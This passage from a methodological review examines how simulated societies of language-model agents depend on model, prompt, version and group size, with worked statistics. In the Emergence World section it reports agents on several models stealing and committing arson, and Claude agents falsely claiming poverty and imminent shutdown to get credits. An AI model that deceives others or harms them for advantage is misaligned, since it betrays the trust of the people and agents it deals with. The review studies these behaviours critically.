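Most of these experiments change one setting and keep the rest at their defaults, so their results may hold only near those defaults. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues instead ran 595 simulations, drawing the settings of each at random. They varied the number of agents (64 to 4,096), the base model, the type of network and the mix of agent types. They also varied whether like-minded agents started out near each other, whether agents saw their own survey answers, and whether a biased news account was present. The base models were small open ones with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and in most runs the researchers had trained them further on social media posts. The agents answered one of three questions, each with two options, at regular intervals.

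To rank the choices, the researchers calculated the share of variance that each one explains:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_k n_k(\bar{y}_k-\bar{y})^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the outcome of run $i$, $\bar{y}$ is the average over all runs, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the average over the $n_k$ runs with option $k$. If the base model explained all the variation in outcomes, every run with the same model would have the same outcome and $\eta^2$ would be 1.

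| Outcome | Most important choice | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Change in consensus | base model (0.090) | seeing own survey answers (0.028) |
| Share of agents changing their answer between surveys | number of agents (0.230) | base model (0.200) |
| How easily a classifier recognises the text as AI-written | base model (0.266) | seeing own survey answers (0.264) |
| Change in opinion assortativity | like-minded agents placed together (0.088) | number of agents (0.037) |

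Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues conclude that the base model matters most. It ranks first for two of the four outcomes, but it explains only 9 per cent of the variance in consensus, the share of agents who give the most popular answer. The settings allow 1,024 combinations, so few runs had exactly the same settings, and the unexplained variance combines run-to-run variation with effects that depend on several settings at once. The type of network does not rank in the top two for any outcome.

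The researchers point out that the effect of population size is probably an artefact. Ten agents read or write at each step, and all agents are surveyed every 250 steps. Between surveys, an agent gets about 39 turns on average in a society of 64 but only about 0.6 in a society of 4,096, so many agents in the larger society have no chance to change their minds. Spacing the surveys by turns per agent would remove this difference.

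The news account had the best-connected position in the network, but it made no significant difference to consensus, to how often agents changed their answers or to how artificial the text seemed. With nearly 300 runs in each condition and a standard deviation of roughly 0.15, the study had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point change in consensus at its strict threshold of p ≤ 0.001. But consensus is a poor measure of persuasion, because it falls when the news account wins agents over to the minority answer and rises when it wins them over to the majority answer. These effects could cancel out across questions or models. The share of agents who chose the answer the news favoured would be a better measure.

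The agents' answers also depended on how the survey was worded. When the researchers screened possible questions, the agents' average probability of choosing Donald Trump over Kamala Harris was 48 per cent with Trump's name first and 15 per cent with Harris's name first. An outcome measured with such a question depends on the order of the names as well as on what happens in the society.

### Reminding agents of their own opinions

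Several simulations put an agent's earlier answers back into its prompt, a detail that a paper could easily leave out. In the runs of Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues, the effect of doing this depended on the model. Among agents based on Qwen2.5-7B, consensus fell by 10.7 points when they did not see their own survey answers and by 0.4 points when they did. Among agents based on Minitaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on data from psychology experiments, it fell by 9.5 points either way. The reminder also changed what agents wrote about. Many brought the survey's topic into every message, which made their posts easier to recognise as artificial.

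Sarangi and colleagues found a related effect when they rebuilt a published echo-chamber simulation on GPT-4o-mini, with five runs per condition. Their agents can change their opinions, unlike those in the network of Ye and colleagues. Polarisation, measured as the variance of opinions, started at 2.13 in every condition. It rose to 2.99 when the prompt reminded agents of their previous opinion, and to 2.70 when it did not. Opinions also moved more than twice as much from step to step without the reminder, so the reminder seems to have anchored agents to their previous opinions.

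The memory design had a comparable effect. The original agents summarise recent events and then merge the summaries into a long-term memory. When agents had a simpler memory, polarisation rose to 2.64 with the reminder and 2.39 without it. Removing both the reminder and the original memory design shrank the increase by about 70 per cent, from 0.86 to 0.26, although the agents still had the same kind of social network.

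Polarisation also depended on which neighbours agents saw. In a stricter version of the simulation, where agents read each other's opinions directly, final polarisation was 2.72 when they saw neighbours with similar views and 1.80 when they saw neighbours with opposing ones. But the correlation between an agent's opinion and those of its neighbours did not fall, at 0.38 in the first case and 0.41 in the second. A researcher could therefore conclude that exposure to opposing views breaks up echo chambers or that it does nothing, depending on which of the two they measured.

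## Changing the model or its version

A researcher can keep every prompt and rule the same and change only the model. A model name such as "GPT-4o" covers a set of choices, though papers often report it as a single one, and most comparisons between models change several of these choices at once.

### What "the model" covers

Meta's downloadable model Llama 3.1 70B Instruct has an unusually informative name. Llama is the family, 3.1 is the release, and 70B means the model has 70 billion weights. "Instruct" refers to post-training, the further training that turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Meta also published Llama 3.1 without this post-training, and in a size with 8 billion weights. These are all different model versions, or checkpoints, but a carelessly written paper might call each of them "Llama 3.1".

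Whoever runs the checkpoint may quantise it, which means storing the weights with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. This slightly changes the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. They also choose the decoding settings, which include the temperature and often a cut-off such as top-k, which limits sampling to the k most likely tokens. Many recent models also write out reasoning before they answer, and a reasoning budget sets how much. In the social network of Sarangi and colleagues, asking agents to reason first sharply reduced their activity.

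Commercial services hide some of these choices from their customers. In their reporting checklist, Downes and colleagues therefore ask for the exact version string, the provider's build identifier, the access date, the decoding settings, the numerical precision and any further training. They ask for these details separately for each role a model plays, since different models may write and classify the agents' posts.

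### Five towns on different models

Emergence World, by Akkil and colleagues, compares models by simulating five towns of ten agents each. Four of the towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models. Every town had the same ten roles, including a scientist, a conflict mediator and a community anchor.

Agents needed energy to stay alive, but it fell constantly and recharging it cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant. Agents could also beg for credits or steal them.

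| Town | Crimes | Alive at the end | Articles added to the constitution | Verified false claims of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 15 | 7 |

Grok's town died out in about four days. GPT-5-mini's lasted less than seven days because its agents neglected the actions they needed to survive. The crime counts come from Akkil and colleagues' own web page about the experiment.

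The two violent towns had similar crime rates, at 5.3 per cent of actions in Gemini's town and 4.6 per cent in Grok's. Much of the gap between their totals of 683 and 183 crimes exists because Gemini's agents lived longer. GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two crimes, partly because they died early, but their crime rate was also low, at 0.4 per cent.

Claude's town looks worse on honesty. Its agents repeatedly told others they had no credits and were about to shut down when the town's ledger showed they had some. The count of 18 overstates how often this happened, because a claim sent to five agents counts five times. A Gemini model did the initial screening for lies in every town and may have missed some in Gemini's own. Still, measuring only crime would not have revealed this behaviour.

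The prompt gives agents conflicting instructions about crime. Agents had to maintain their "influence", and the prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to raise it, but also says that physical violence is criminal. The conflict mediator's role description recommends "physical confrontations", and the intelligence specialist's includes the advice to "take what you can". The crime count therefore shows how each model resolved the conflict. A prompt without it might have produced much smaller differences between models.

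### What the towns show about the models

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times but published numbers from only one representative run of each. They report that the numbers varied between runs while the general character of each town stayed the same. If so, the gap between Claude's town and Gemini's is unlikely to be due to chance. But they don't say how many runs they did, what happened in the other runs or how they chose the representative ones.

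Those runs matter because violence in these towns led to more violence. On the first day in Grok's town, the intelligence specialist punched the conflict mediator, who punched back within a minute. The resource strategist robbed the mediator about an hour later, and by the end of the day five agents had broken the rules. If nobody throws the first punch, the fortnight could go very differently. The most useful figure would therefore be the share of towns that escalate with each model. Even if four out of four towns stayed peaceful, the chance of escalation could still be almost one in two, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

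Whether outcomes count as consistent also depends on who judges them. The researchers assigned labels such as "collapse" and "dysfunction" themselves, using written criteria. The criteria for dysfunction require an intact population, yet they gave that label to GPT-5-mini's town after all its agents had died.

If the differences do recur, several features of the set-up could contribute to them:

- Each prompt contained a line telling the agent which model powered its "brain". Changing the model therefore changed the persona slightly, and an agent told that it is Grok may act as it expects Grok to act.
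- The Grok agents used a version with reasoning switched off. The paper doesn't report a reasoning setting for the others.
- Every model ran at its vendor's default temperature, so the amount of randomness may have differed.
- Agents could act only by calling tools, one at a time. A model that handles tools badly could starve without being any less willing to cooperate.

Akkil and colleagues describe the schedules of live news and weather as identical across towns, so differences in the news feed can't explain why one town burned and another did not. The live feeds make the experiment harder to repeat, because agents in a town started in another month would read different news unless somebody had saved the old feed. Agents could also search the internet, which gave them different information once their searches differed.

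The experiment therefore supports a claim about the combination of model, prompt and settings. In this setup, agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 formed an orderly town and those built on Gemini 3 Flash did not. Akkil and colleagues make no causal claims about the models and warn against ranking them. They describe the four models as matched on cost, but Sonnet is a tier above Haiku, Anthropic's small model, while the "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" models are their vendors' cheaper lines. Claude may have done better partly because Sonnet is a more capable model.

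A comparison of models under one prompt also can't show how they would compare under another. When Ye and colleagues wrote the persona as bullet points in a Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fell sharply on two models but barely changed on DeepSeek. They conclude that checking a few models can miss fragility, since a researcher who had tested only DeepSeek would have called the result robust to the persona's layout.

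### The mixed town

The fifth town had two agents on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini. The Claude agents committed crimes there, though Claude agents had committed none in their own town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its neighbours.

This finding rests on three acts by one agent, the risk researcher Kade. Flora, a resource strategist running on Gemini, had burned down Kade's home twice. On the tenth day Kade threatened Flora and then robbed it twice. The threat doesn't count as a crime under the paper's definition. Retaliation for arson is also weak evidence that Kade had adopted Flora's norms.

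The numbers can't establish a change in Kade's behaviour either. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed town and 1,826 in the Claude town. At Kade's rate in the mixed town, 1,826 actions would include about 1.3 violations on average, and if violations occurred independently, there would be none about a quarter of the time. The clean records of the nine other agents in the Claude town make a real difference more plausible, but Kade's three violations in the mixed town were part of a single quarrel, so they are closer to one event than to three.

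Grok's change was far larger. Its agents committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions in the mixed town, compared with about 105 expected at their all-Grok rate. Peaceful neighbours may have restrained them, as Akkil and colleagues propose, but the roles assigned to Grok may also explain the drop. In the mixed town, Grok ran the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. Gemini ran the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, who had joined the intelligence specialist in the first fights of the all-Grok town.

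The three Gemini agents also behaved differently from one another. Violations made up 7.8 per cent of Flora's actions, 3.1 per cent of the behaviour analyst's and 0.6 per cent of the conflict mediator's. Each role had only one model in this town, so the effects of role and model can't be separated. Researchers could separate them by running several mixed towns and moving the models between roles each time.

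Even the crime totals are uncertain. The web page gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's counts for individual agents add up to 237. The paper also attributes 28 acts of arson to Flora in one place and 56 in another.

### Which word wins

The naming game is a much simpler society, and researchers can repeat it hundreds of times. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), two agents from a group of 24 meet at random and each picks a name from a short list. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt describes its last five meetings, including both players' choices, but doesn't mention a wider group. The program shuffles the list every time, so a model that tends to pick the first name doesn't give any particular name an advantage.

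The groups came to agree on one name, although they were not rewarded for agreeing as a group. With ten letters to choose from as names, three of the four models took about 15 rounds to agree, and Llama 2 took longer. Each round consisted of as many meetings as there were agents. The letters that groups tended to settle on differed between models.

The researchers then allowed only two letters, Q and M. With no memory of earlier meetings, agents on all four models picked each letter about half the time, but the groups did not choose the two letters equally often.

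| Model | Runs in which M won | Agents needed to overturn M | Agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The last two columns come from a follow-up experiment. The group started in full agreement on one letter, and the researchers added agents that always played the other. They recorded how many of these agents it took to convert the rest. A group on Llama 3.1 that started with Q abandoned it even when no such agents were added.

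Flint Ashery and colleagues report a collective bias in all four models, but the evidence for Claude is weak. Claude's split was 26 to 14, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time. The two letters were also equally hard to overturn.

The bias on Llama 3.1 comes from how the model responds to a history of play. After one failed meeting, an agent nearly always switches to the letter its partner used, whether that was M or Q. The bias appears after two failures. An agent that failed with M and then Q picks M next 84.8 per cent of the time, but one that failed with Q and then M picks Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. These rates would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. Averaged over the likely histories, an agent's third choice is M with a probability of 56.3 per cent. Each M played then enters a partner's memory, which increases M's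 lead.

These models differ in how they respond to histories that arise only when agents interact, so a test of single agents without a history would not have predicted the difference.

### The same model in larger groups

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, varied both the model and the group size. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and replaced letters with eleven pairs of socially loaded words.

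Calling a model for every move in a group of thousands of agents would cost too much. But an agent that remembers up to five meetings, each with four possible combinations of choices, has only 1,365 possible histories. The researchers tabulated the model's probability of choosing each word after each history and drew the agents' moves from the table. The results closely matched those from groups that called the model directly.

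In groups of 24 agents, different models often led to different word choices. Given "her" and "his", groups on QwQ and Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although single agents had nearly the same preferences on all four models. Llama groups were the most predictable, choosing the same word from each pair in almost every run. GPT-4o groups showed only mild biases.

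Group size also affected the results. When GPT-4o agents chose between the words "White" and "African", groups of 3 settled on "African" in 59.9 per cent of runs, groups of 10 in 72.0 per cent, groups of 100 in 98.1 per cent and groups of 1,000 in every run. When the words were "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay".

An equation for an infinitely large group explains why chance loses its influence. Let $x_k$ be the share of agents whose memory is $k$, and let $P_k(i,j)$ be the probability that an agent with memory $i$ has memory $k$ after meeting one with memory $j$. Then:

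$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_i \sum_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j)$$

The first term removes agents whose memory changes when they play, and the sum adds those who arrive at memory $k$. The equation contains no randomness, so a group that starts with empty memories always follows the same path, usually to full agreement on one word. The model affects the equation only through $P_k(i,j)$, and two models with different probabilities can lead their groups to different words. In a small group, a few chance matches early on can push the agents off that path and towards the other word.

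The group size at which the winner becomes certain depends on both the model and the words. Two agents are enough for Llama with "short" and "tall", while QwQ with "Black" and "White" needs about 10,000. With "less" and "more", large Llama groups never settle on one word, because agreement on either is unstable. A comparison of models at one group size may therefore not hold at another.

Zheng and colleagues found that group size made no significant difference, which seems to conflict with this result. But they used small groups, at most doubled their size, and scored only the direction of each effect. GPT-4o's preference for "African" would also look stable by that standard, because its direction stays the same from 3 agents to 1,000.

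Each population in these naming games ran on a single model, and any agent could meet any other. Flint and colleagues name mixed populations and structured networks as the next steps. Their models are well over a year old, so the winners may be out of date. Anyone with access to a newer model's token probabilities can build a new table.

### From one checkpoint to the next

There is little direct evidence on whether updating a model within one family changes a simulated society less than switching vendors does. The closest comparison is the naming game with Llama 2, 3 and 3.1, but the test conditions differed between versions. Llama 2 ran on the researchers' own hardware in a 4-bit format, while a hosting service ran the other two. In the tests of how many agents it takes to overturn a letter, Llama 3 was also tested with twice as many agents as the others, a memory of three meetings instead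 of five, and only three runs.

Updating Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 changed how well groups resisted pressure, but not which letter won. The two versions can be compared fairly on the winning letter, and M won 40 times out of 40 with both. Because a 100 per cent result can hide differences, Flint Ashery and colleagues also started groups of 24 in full agreement on M. Without any disturbance, Llama 3 agents never left M, while Llama 3.1 agents occasionally did but came back. When one agent kept playing Q, Llama 3.1 groups stayed with M, but some Llama 3 agents moved so far towards Q that their memories briefly contained only successful meetings on Q.

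Post-training can matter too. Flint Ashery and colleagues compared the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 with the base version, which had no post-training. After a failed meeting, an Instruct agent switched to its partner's name at least 95 per cent of the time. A base agent switched only 29 per cent of the time from one name and 59 per cent from the other. The base version still developed a bias by the second meeting, so post-training is not the only source of collective bias. The comparison also changed the names from letters to random strings and stored the base model in a 4-bit format, so post-training may not account for the whole gap. In this comparison, the researchers measured single agents' probabilities and did not run a society on the base version.

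Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, tested altered checkpoints in a simulated society. They placed 625 agents on a grid, where each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours, and compared nine open models with people who had played the same game. Two of the models were "abliterated" versions of Llama 3.1, edited to stop them refusing requests. Cooperation among these agents followed a different course than among agents using the original models. An edit meant to affect refusals therefore seems to have changed how a society cooperates, although the larger edited model was also in a 4-bit format, which may have contributed.

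These researchers used Llama 4 for the rest of the study because it came closest to people's average cooperation. On the grid, its agents cooperated in 29.1 per cent of rounds on average, against 36.8 per cent for people. But the agents were far too alike, with a standard deviation between individuals of 6.9 points, compared with 17.0 for people. The same was true of agents using Qwen3 32B, the next best model.

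Models of similar size and type can produce different outcomes, so each model has to be tested. *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* (2025) sorted models into four groups by size and reasoning ability and had them discuss contested topics. Agents running on Qwen2.5-72B ended their discussions far more divided than agents running on the other models in its group.

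### The same name on a different day

A researcher may change the model without knowing it. This worry became prominent in 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou showed that the March and June versions of GPT-4 performed very differently on some tasks. Both versions were published, so a researcher could avoid the change by requesting a dated one, but newer evidence suggests that this may not be enough.

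*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) studied agents that adapt to the verdicts of an evaluating model. In May 2026, with GPT-4o as the evaluator, the measured coupling between agents and evaluator averaged 1.18 over eight runs. In June, the same protocol with the same dated version, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, gave exactly zero in all eight runs. The researchers regard a silent update to the model as the only plausible explanation. But a fault elsewhere deserves more consideration, because eight results of exactly zero could also mean that the program had stopped reading the evaluator's answers properly. Whatever the cause, a team that had started in June would have reached the opposite conclusion.

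*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested a single model on moral questions. Between June and August, one component of the model's bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same, although the checkpoint name did not change. The model also began to refuse two questions about veterinary cases. In June it had reasoned before answering in 59 per cent of repetitions. When the researchers later requested maximum effort to bring the reasoning back, it reasoned every time, which created a new condition instead of restoring the old one. The weights may never have changed, since a provider can alter how the service triggers reasoning.

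Neither study involved a society of the kind described here, and nobody has yet measured how much such drift changes a collective outcome. If a team runs its baseline in May and its new persona in June, any change the provider makes in between becomes part of the persona's apparent effect, and more runs won't remove it. Alternating the two conditions day by day spreads the change over both. Repeating a small set of fixed test prompts with each batch can also reveal a shift, if the prompts test the behaviour that changed.

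## How interaction enlarges or damps small differences

Suppose two agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They cooperate until either of them defects, and after that neither cooperates again. Until then, each decision has a 1 per cent chance of being a defection. Cooperation survives the game only if all 20 decisions are cooperative. If a new persona raises the chance of defection to 5 per cent, far fewer pairs get through:

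$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82, \qquad 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

A change of 4 percentage points in a single decision becomes a change of 46 points in the share of pairs that cooperate to the end.

How much the difference grows depends on which outcome is measured and how long the game lasts. The cooperation rate over all moves falls by less, from 90.6 to 62.5 per cent. In a game of 20 rounds, the gap in surviving pairs widens to 54 points. After 100 rounds it is only 13 points, because few pairs last that long even when defection is rare.

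Some of this growth would occur without a second agent. If the partner always cooperates, an agent with the same rule stops cooperating after its own first defection, and its cooperation rate falls from 94.7 to 76.2 per cent, which accounts for 18 of the 28 points. The other 10 arise because a second agent can defect first. If the partner always defects, the new persona changes the cooperation rate by less than half a point, because cooperation ends after the first round.

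### A group near a tipping point

In larger groups, a small difference can decide whether a majority forms at all. Let $m$ be the share of agents who hold opinion A minus the share who hold opinion B, so that $m = 0$ is an even split and $m = 1$ is full agreement on A. Suppose each agent sees everyone else's opinion and picks A with this probability:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

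The number $\beta$ measures how strongly agents follow the majority. At $\beta = 0$ they toss a coin, and at a very high $\beta$ they nearly always join the larger side. A large group settles where the opinions agents pick reproduce the split they see:

$$m = \tanh(\beta m)$$

When 60 per cent of the group holds A, an agent with $\beta = 0.95$ picks A 59.4 per cent of the time, so the majority shrinks a little with each update and the group drifts back to an even split. With $\beta = 1.1$, the agent picks A 60.8 per cent of the time, and the majority grows until $m$ reaches about 0.5, a 75/25 split. A difference of 1.4 percentage points in each agent's probability of picking A thus leads to an even split in one group and a three-to-one majority in the other.

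The tipping point is at $\beta = 1$. Far above it, the same change has very little effect. Raising $\beta$ from 2 to 2.15 increases the majority from 97.9 to 98.5 per cent.

Classical opinion models have tipping points too. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) describes a model in which agents meet in random groups and everyone adopts their group's majority opinion, with ties going to a favoured opinion. If every group has four members, the favoured opinion takes over whenever more than about 23 per cent of agents hold it at the start.

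### Majority-following in language models

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) found that this formula fits nine of ten language models well, all except GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each agent saw a list of the other agents' opinions, labelled with meaningless letters, and said which one it wanted to support. In groups of 50, agents on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while those on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

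A group of $N$ agents reaches full agreement quickly only if $\beta$ exceeds roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000, so a $\beta$ just above 1 is not enough. For most models, $\beta$ also falls as the list of opinions gets longer. It is estimated to drop below the required value at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

Prompt wording also affected majority-following. Two of the five wordings tested gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve, while GPT-4 Turbo's curve was stable.

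Itkin (2026) measured $\beta$ for newer models in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*. DeepSeek's was about 1.9 at every group size tested. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even slim majorities so reliably that their $\beta$ was too high to measure. A modest change in how strongly such agents follow the majority would barely affect how much they agree. But when they start from an even split, the side that gains a slight lead will probably win, so a small difference can still decide which opinion they agree on.

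GPT-4o's $\beta$ was about 7 but fell as the group grew. When Itkin added a count of each opinion to the prompt, the decline disappeared. Agents could already work out the count from the list, much as they could work out Ye and colleagues' added summary statistics from the game histories. Yet Itkin's results imply that the count lets GPT-4o groups agree at sizes where they otherwise could not.

GPT-4o's difficulty with weak majorities in long lists seems to arise when it has to choose an opinion for itself, so a simple counting test would not reveal it. Itkin concludes that the model has trouble identifying a weak majority in a long list, but it did well on long lists when Itkin asked only which opinion was more common. In the earlier study, De Marzo and colleagues also found that models could identify the majority in lists of 501 letters about as well as in short ones.

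### When the starting point matters

Real opinions are rarely neutral to a model. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, therefore added a bias, $h$, towards one of the two opinions:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\right\}$$

If $\beta$ is above 1 and the bias is small, the group has two stable outcomes, one on each side. It can then remain on the side its agents would not choose by themselves. This is possible only while the size of the bias is below a critical value:

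$$h_c = \sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}}$$

For $\beta = 2$, the critical bias is about 0.27. In a large group with a bias of 0.25, an agent faced with an even split picks the favoured opinion with a probability of 73 per cent. In a large group with a bias of 0.28, the probability is 75 per cent. If both groups start with 95 per cent of agents holding the other opinion, 90 per cent of the first group still hold it after the group settles, while 99 per cent of the second end up with the favoured one. If both groups start evenly split, about 99 per cent of each end up with the favoured opinion, so a test that always begins from an even split would miss the difference.

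De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues found that groups of 50 agents on Gemma 3 27B could end up favouring either of two opinions, depending on how many agents started with each. When the options were "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups that started evenly split always moved towards the first. When 90 per cent of agents started with the second, nearly every group stayed there. Groups on Llama 3.1 8B moved towards the first option from every starting point. According to the fitted values for 100 pairs of opinions, more than 60 per cent of the pairs had two stable outcomes on Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 30 per cent on GPT-5 mini.

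These researchers also compared five introductions to the prompt, including one that called the other agents "fellow AI assistants" and one that described a survey. The shape of the curve stayed the same, but $\beta$ and $h$ shifted. For some pairs of opinions, that could change whether a group has one stable outcome or two. This is an inference from individual choices, and the study did not run groups with each introduction.

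A temporary change can also have a lasting effect. The researchers added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification to a group of 50, then later removed them. The 50 had adopted this opinion and kept it after the removal, although none of them remembered earlier rounds. Two groups with identical prompts, models and agents can therefore differ because their histories differ.

### Private errors cancel, shared ones do not

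Averaging over many agents damps independent differences. If each of 100 agents misreads the inflation rate by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, their average error has a standard deviation of 0.02 points. If the agents instead belong to five equal communities whose members all share one error, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.09 points, and adding agents to each community does not reduce it.

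Itkin tested the effect of errors in agents' decisions, using formulas fitted to DeepSeek's decisions in a simulated economy. For decisions about how much to consume, the effect of private errors shrank with the square root of the number of agents, but the effect of errors shared within communities did not. For decisions about whether to work, even private errors had a small effect that persisted as agents were added, because the response was curved and an error in one direction changed behaviour more than an equal error in the other.

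A reworded instruction goes to every agent, so its effect resembles an error they all share. Adding agents reduces the noise around that effect but does not remove the effect.

Reasoning before answering may damp the effect of wording within each agent. In the same economy, Itkin described one inflation figure in either plain or more dramatic language, and measured the correlation between unemployment and inflation among 100 simulated households. The dramatic wording changed the correlation from −0.43 to +0.04 without reasoning, but only from −0.73 to −0.66 with it. The households ran on the fitted formulas, so nobody has yet shown the same damping in a society of language-model agents.

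### Two agents compared with fixed opponents

To measure what interaction adds, Ye and colleagues had agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma against another agent with the same persona and, separately, against four programs with fixed strategies. Always-Cooperate and Always-Defect never change their move, Random chooses either move with equal probability, and Tit-for-Tat cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move.

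For each change of persona, let $\Delta_o$ be the change in cooperation against opponent $o$. The sensitivity against fixed opponents is the average size of the four changes, and the gap $A$ compares it with the sensitivity between two agents:

$$S_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{o}|\Delta_o|, \qquad A = S_{\text{two agents}} - S_{\text{fixed}}$$

A positive $A$ means amplification and a negative $A$ means attenuation. Each cell in the table gives the sensitivity against fixed opponents, then the sensitivity between two agents, with $A$ in brackets. All figures are in percentage points, and "n.s." marks gaps whose 95 per cent interval includes zero.

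| Model | Prose or bullets | Prose or table | Bullets or table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 → 75.2 (+48.1) | 58.9 → 1.2 (−57.8) | 31.8 → 74.0 (+42.2) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 → 77.7 (+46.2) | 42.9 → 14.3 (−28.6) | 24.4 → 63.3 (+38.9) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 → 35.7 (+28.7) | 7.4 → 36.0 (+28.6) | 0.4 → 0.3 (−0.1, n.s.) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 → 1.3 (−8.7) | 5.5 → 7.7 (+2.2, n.s.) | 5.4 → 6.3 (+0.9, n.s.) |

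Retaliation could explain the amplification. If bullet points make an agent slightly more likely to defect, its partner may defect in return, as in the example of the pair that never forgives. Three of the four programs ignore the agent's moves, so they cannot retaliate.

The fall from 58.9 to 1.2 points is more surprising. With a prose persona or a table, two GPT-5.2 agents cooperate almost all the time, and mutual cooperation can hide large differences between personas. For example, suppose one persona always cooperates and another plays Tit-for-Tat. Two agents with either persona cooperate in every round, so they never reach a situation in which the personas would act differently, and the sensitivity between two agents is zero. Against Always-Defect, however, the first persona cooperates in every round and the second only in the first round, a difference of 90 points. The expected difference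 is 45 points against Random and zero against the other two programs. The average over the four is about 34 points, so $A$ is −34.

This can't fully explain the GPT-5.2 result. The gap between the prose and table personas averaged 58.9 points over four opponents, and it could not have exceeded 50 if they had differed only against Random and Always-Defect. They must also have differed against Always-Cooperate or Tit-for-Tat. But both of those programs cooperate with an agent that keeps cooperating, so the agent sees the same history as it would with a cooperative partner, and with such a partner both personas cooperated almost throughout.

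The difference in prompts is a likely reason. An agent facing a program is told that its opponent "follows a fixed external policy", while an agent facing another agent is told that the other player is a model with the same prompt framing. An agent whose persona recommends looking for exploitable patterns has more reason to test a fixed policy than to test a copy of itself. The gap $A$ therefore combines the effect of interaction with the effect of describing the opponent differently.

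The first round could help separate these effects. Neither player has seen a move yet, so any real gap must come from the prompts rather than interaction. Ye and colleagues calculate $A$ for each round, but they do not use round one this way. Giving both kinds of opponent the same description would remove the problem.

In the two-agent games, both players receive the new persona. Games between one agent with a prose persona and one with a bulleted persona would show how much of the 75-point fall can come from changing just one player. Thirty such games would take only 600 model calls.

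The choice of programs also affects $A$. In the Tit-for-Tat example, replacing Random with a second program that always cooperates would lower the average from 34 to about 23 points, even though both personas stay the same.

Ye and colleagues made 48 comparisons of this kind across all their changes to personas, game descriptions and histories. Interaction significantly enlarged the effect in 9 of them and reduced it in 15, and they found no clear difference in the other 24. They did not correct these results for multiple testing, so two or three could be false positives.

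Claude accounted for 10 of the 15 reductions, including all nine comparisons of game descriptions and histories. Gemini had four increases and no reductions. Claude may have cooperated so consistently with another agent that changing the description could make little difference.

### From a persona's layout to a network

Ye and colleagues compared bulleted and prose personas in their simulated social network, recording both what agents did and whom they interacted with. The bulleted personas give an agent's stance as a number from −2 to 2 and explain the scale, while the prose personas give it in words, such as "strongly oppose".

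The researchers matched decisions by the same agent in the same round of paired runs to see where behaviour changed. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action, such as posting or replying, 99.7 per cent of the time, but chose the same agent to repost or reply to only 55.1 per cent of the time. By round 15, stance assortativity was 0.194 lower with prose.

| Prose compared with bullets | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
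|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of action (%) | 99.7 | 93.6 | 85.0 | 66.3 |
| Same target (%) | 55.1 | 59.3 | 61.0 | 14.4 |
| Change in cross-group targeting (points) | +5.15 | −0.93 | +2.31 | −7.35 |
| Change in same-group share (points) | −5.1 | +1.0 | −2.3 | +7.2 |
| Change in stance assortativity | −0.194 | −0.002 (n.s.) | −0.035 | −0.023 (n.s.) |

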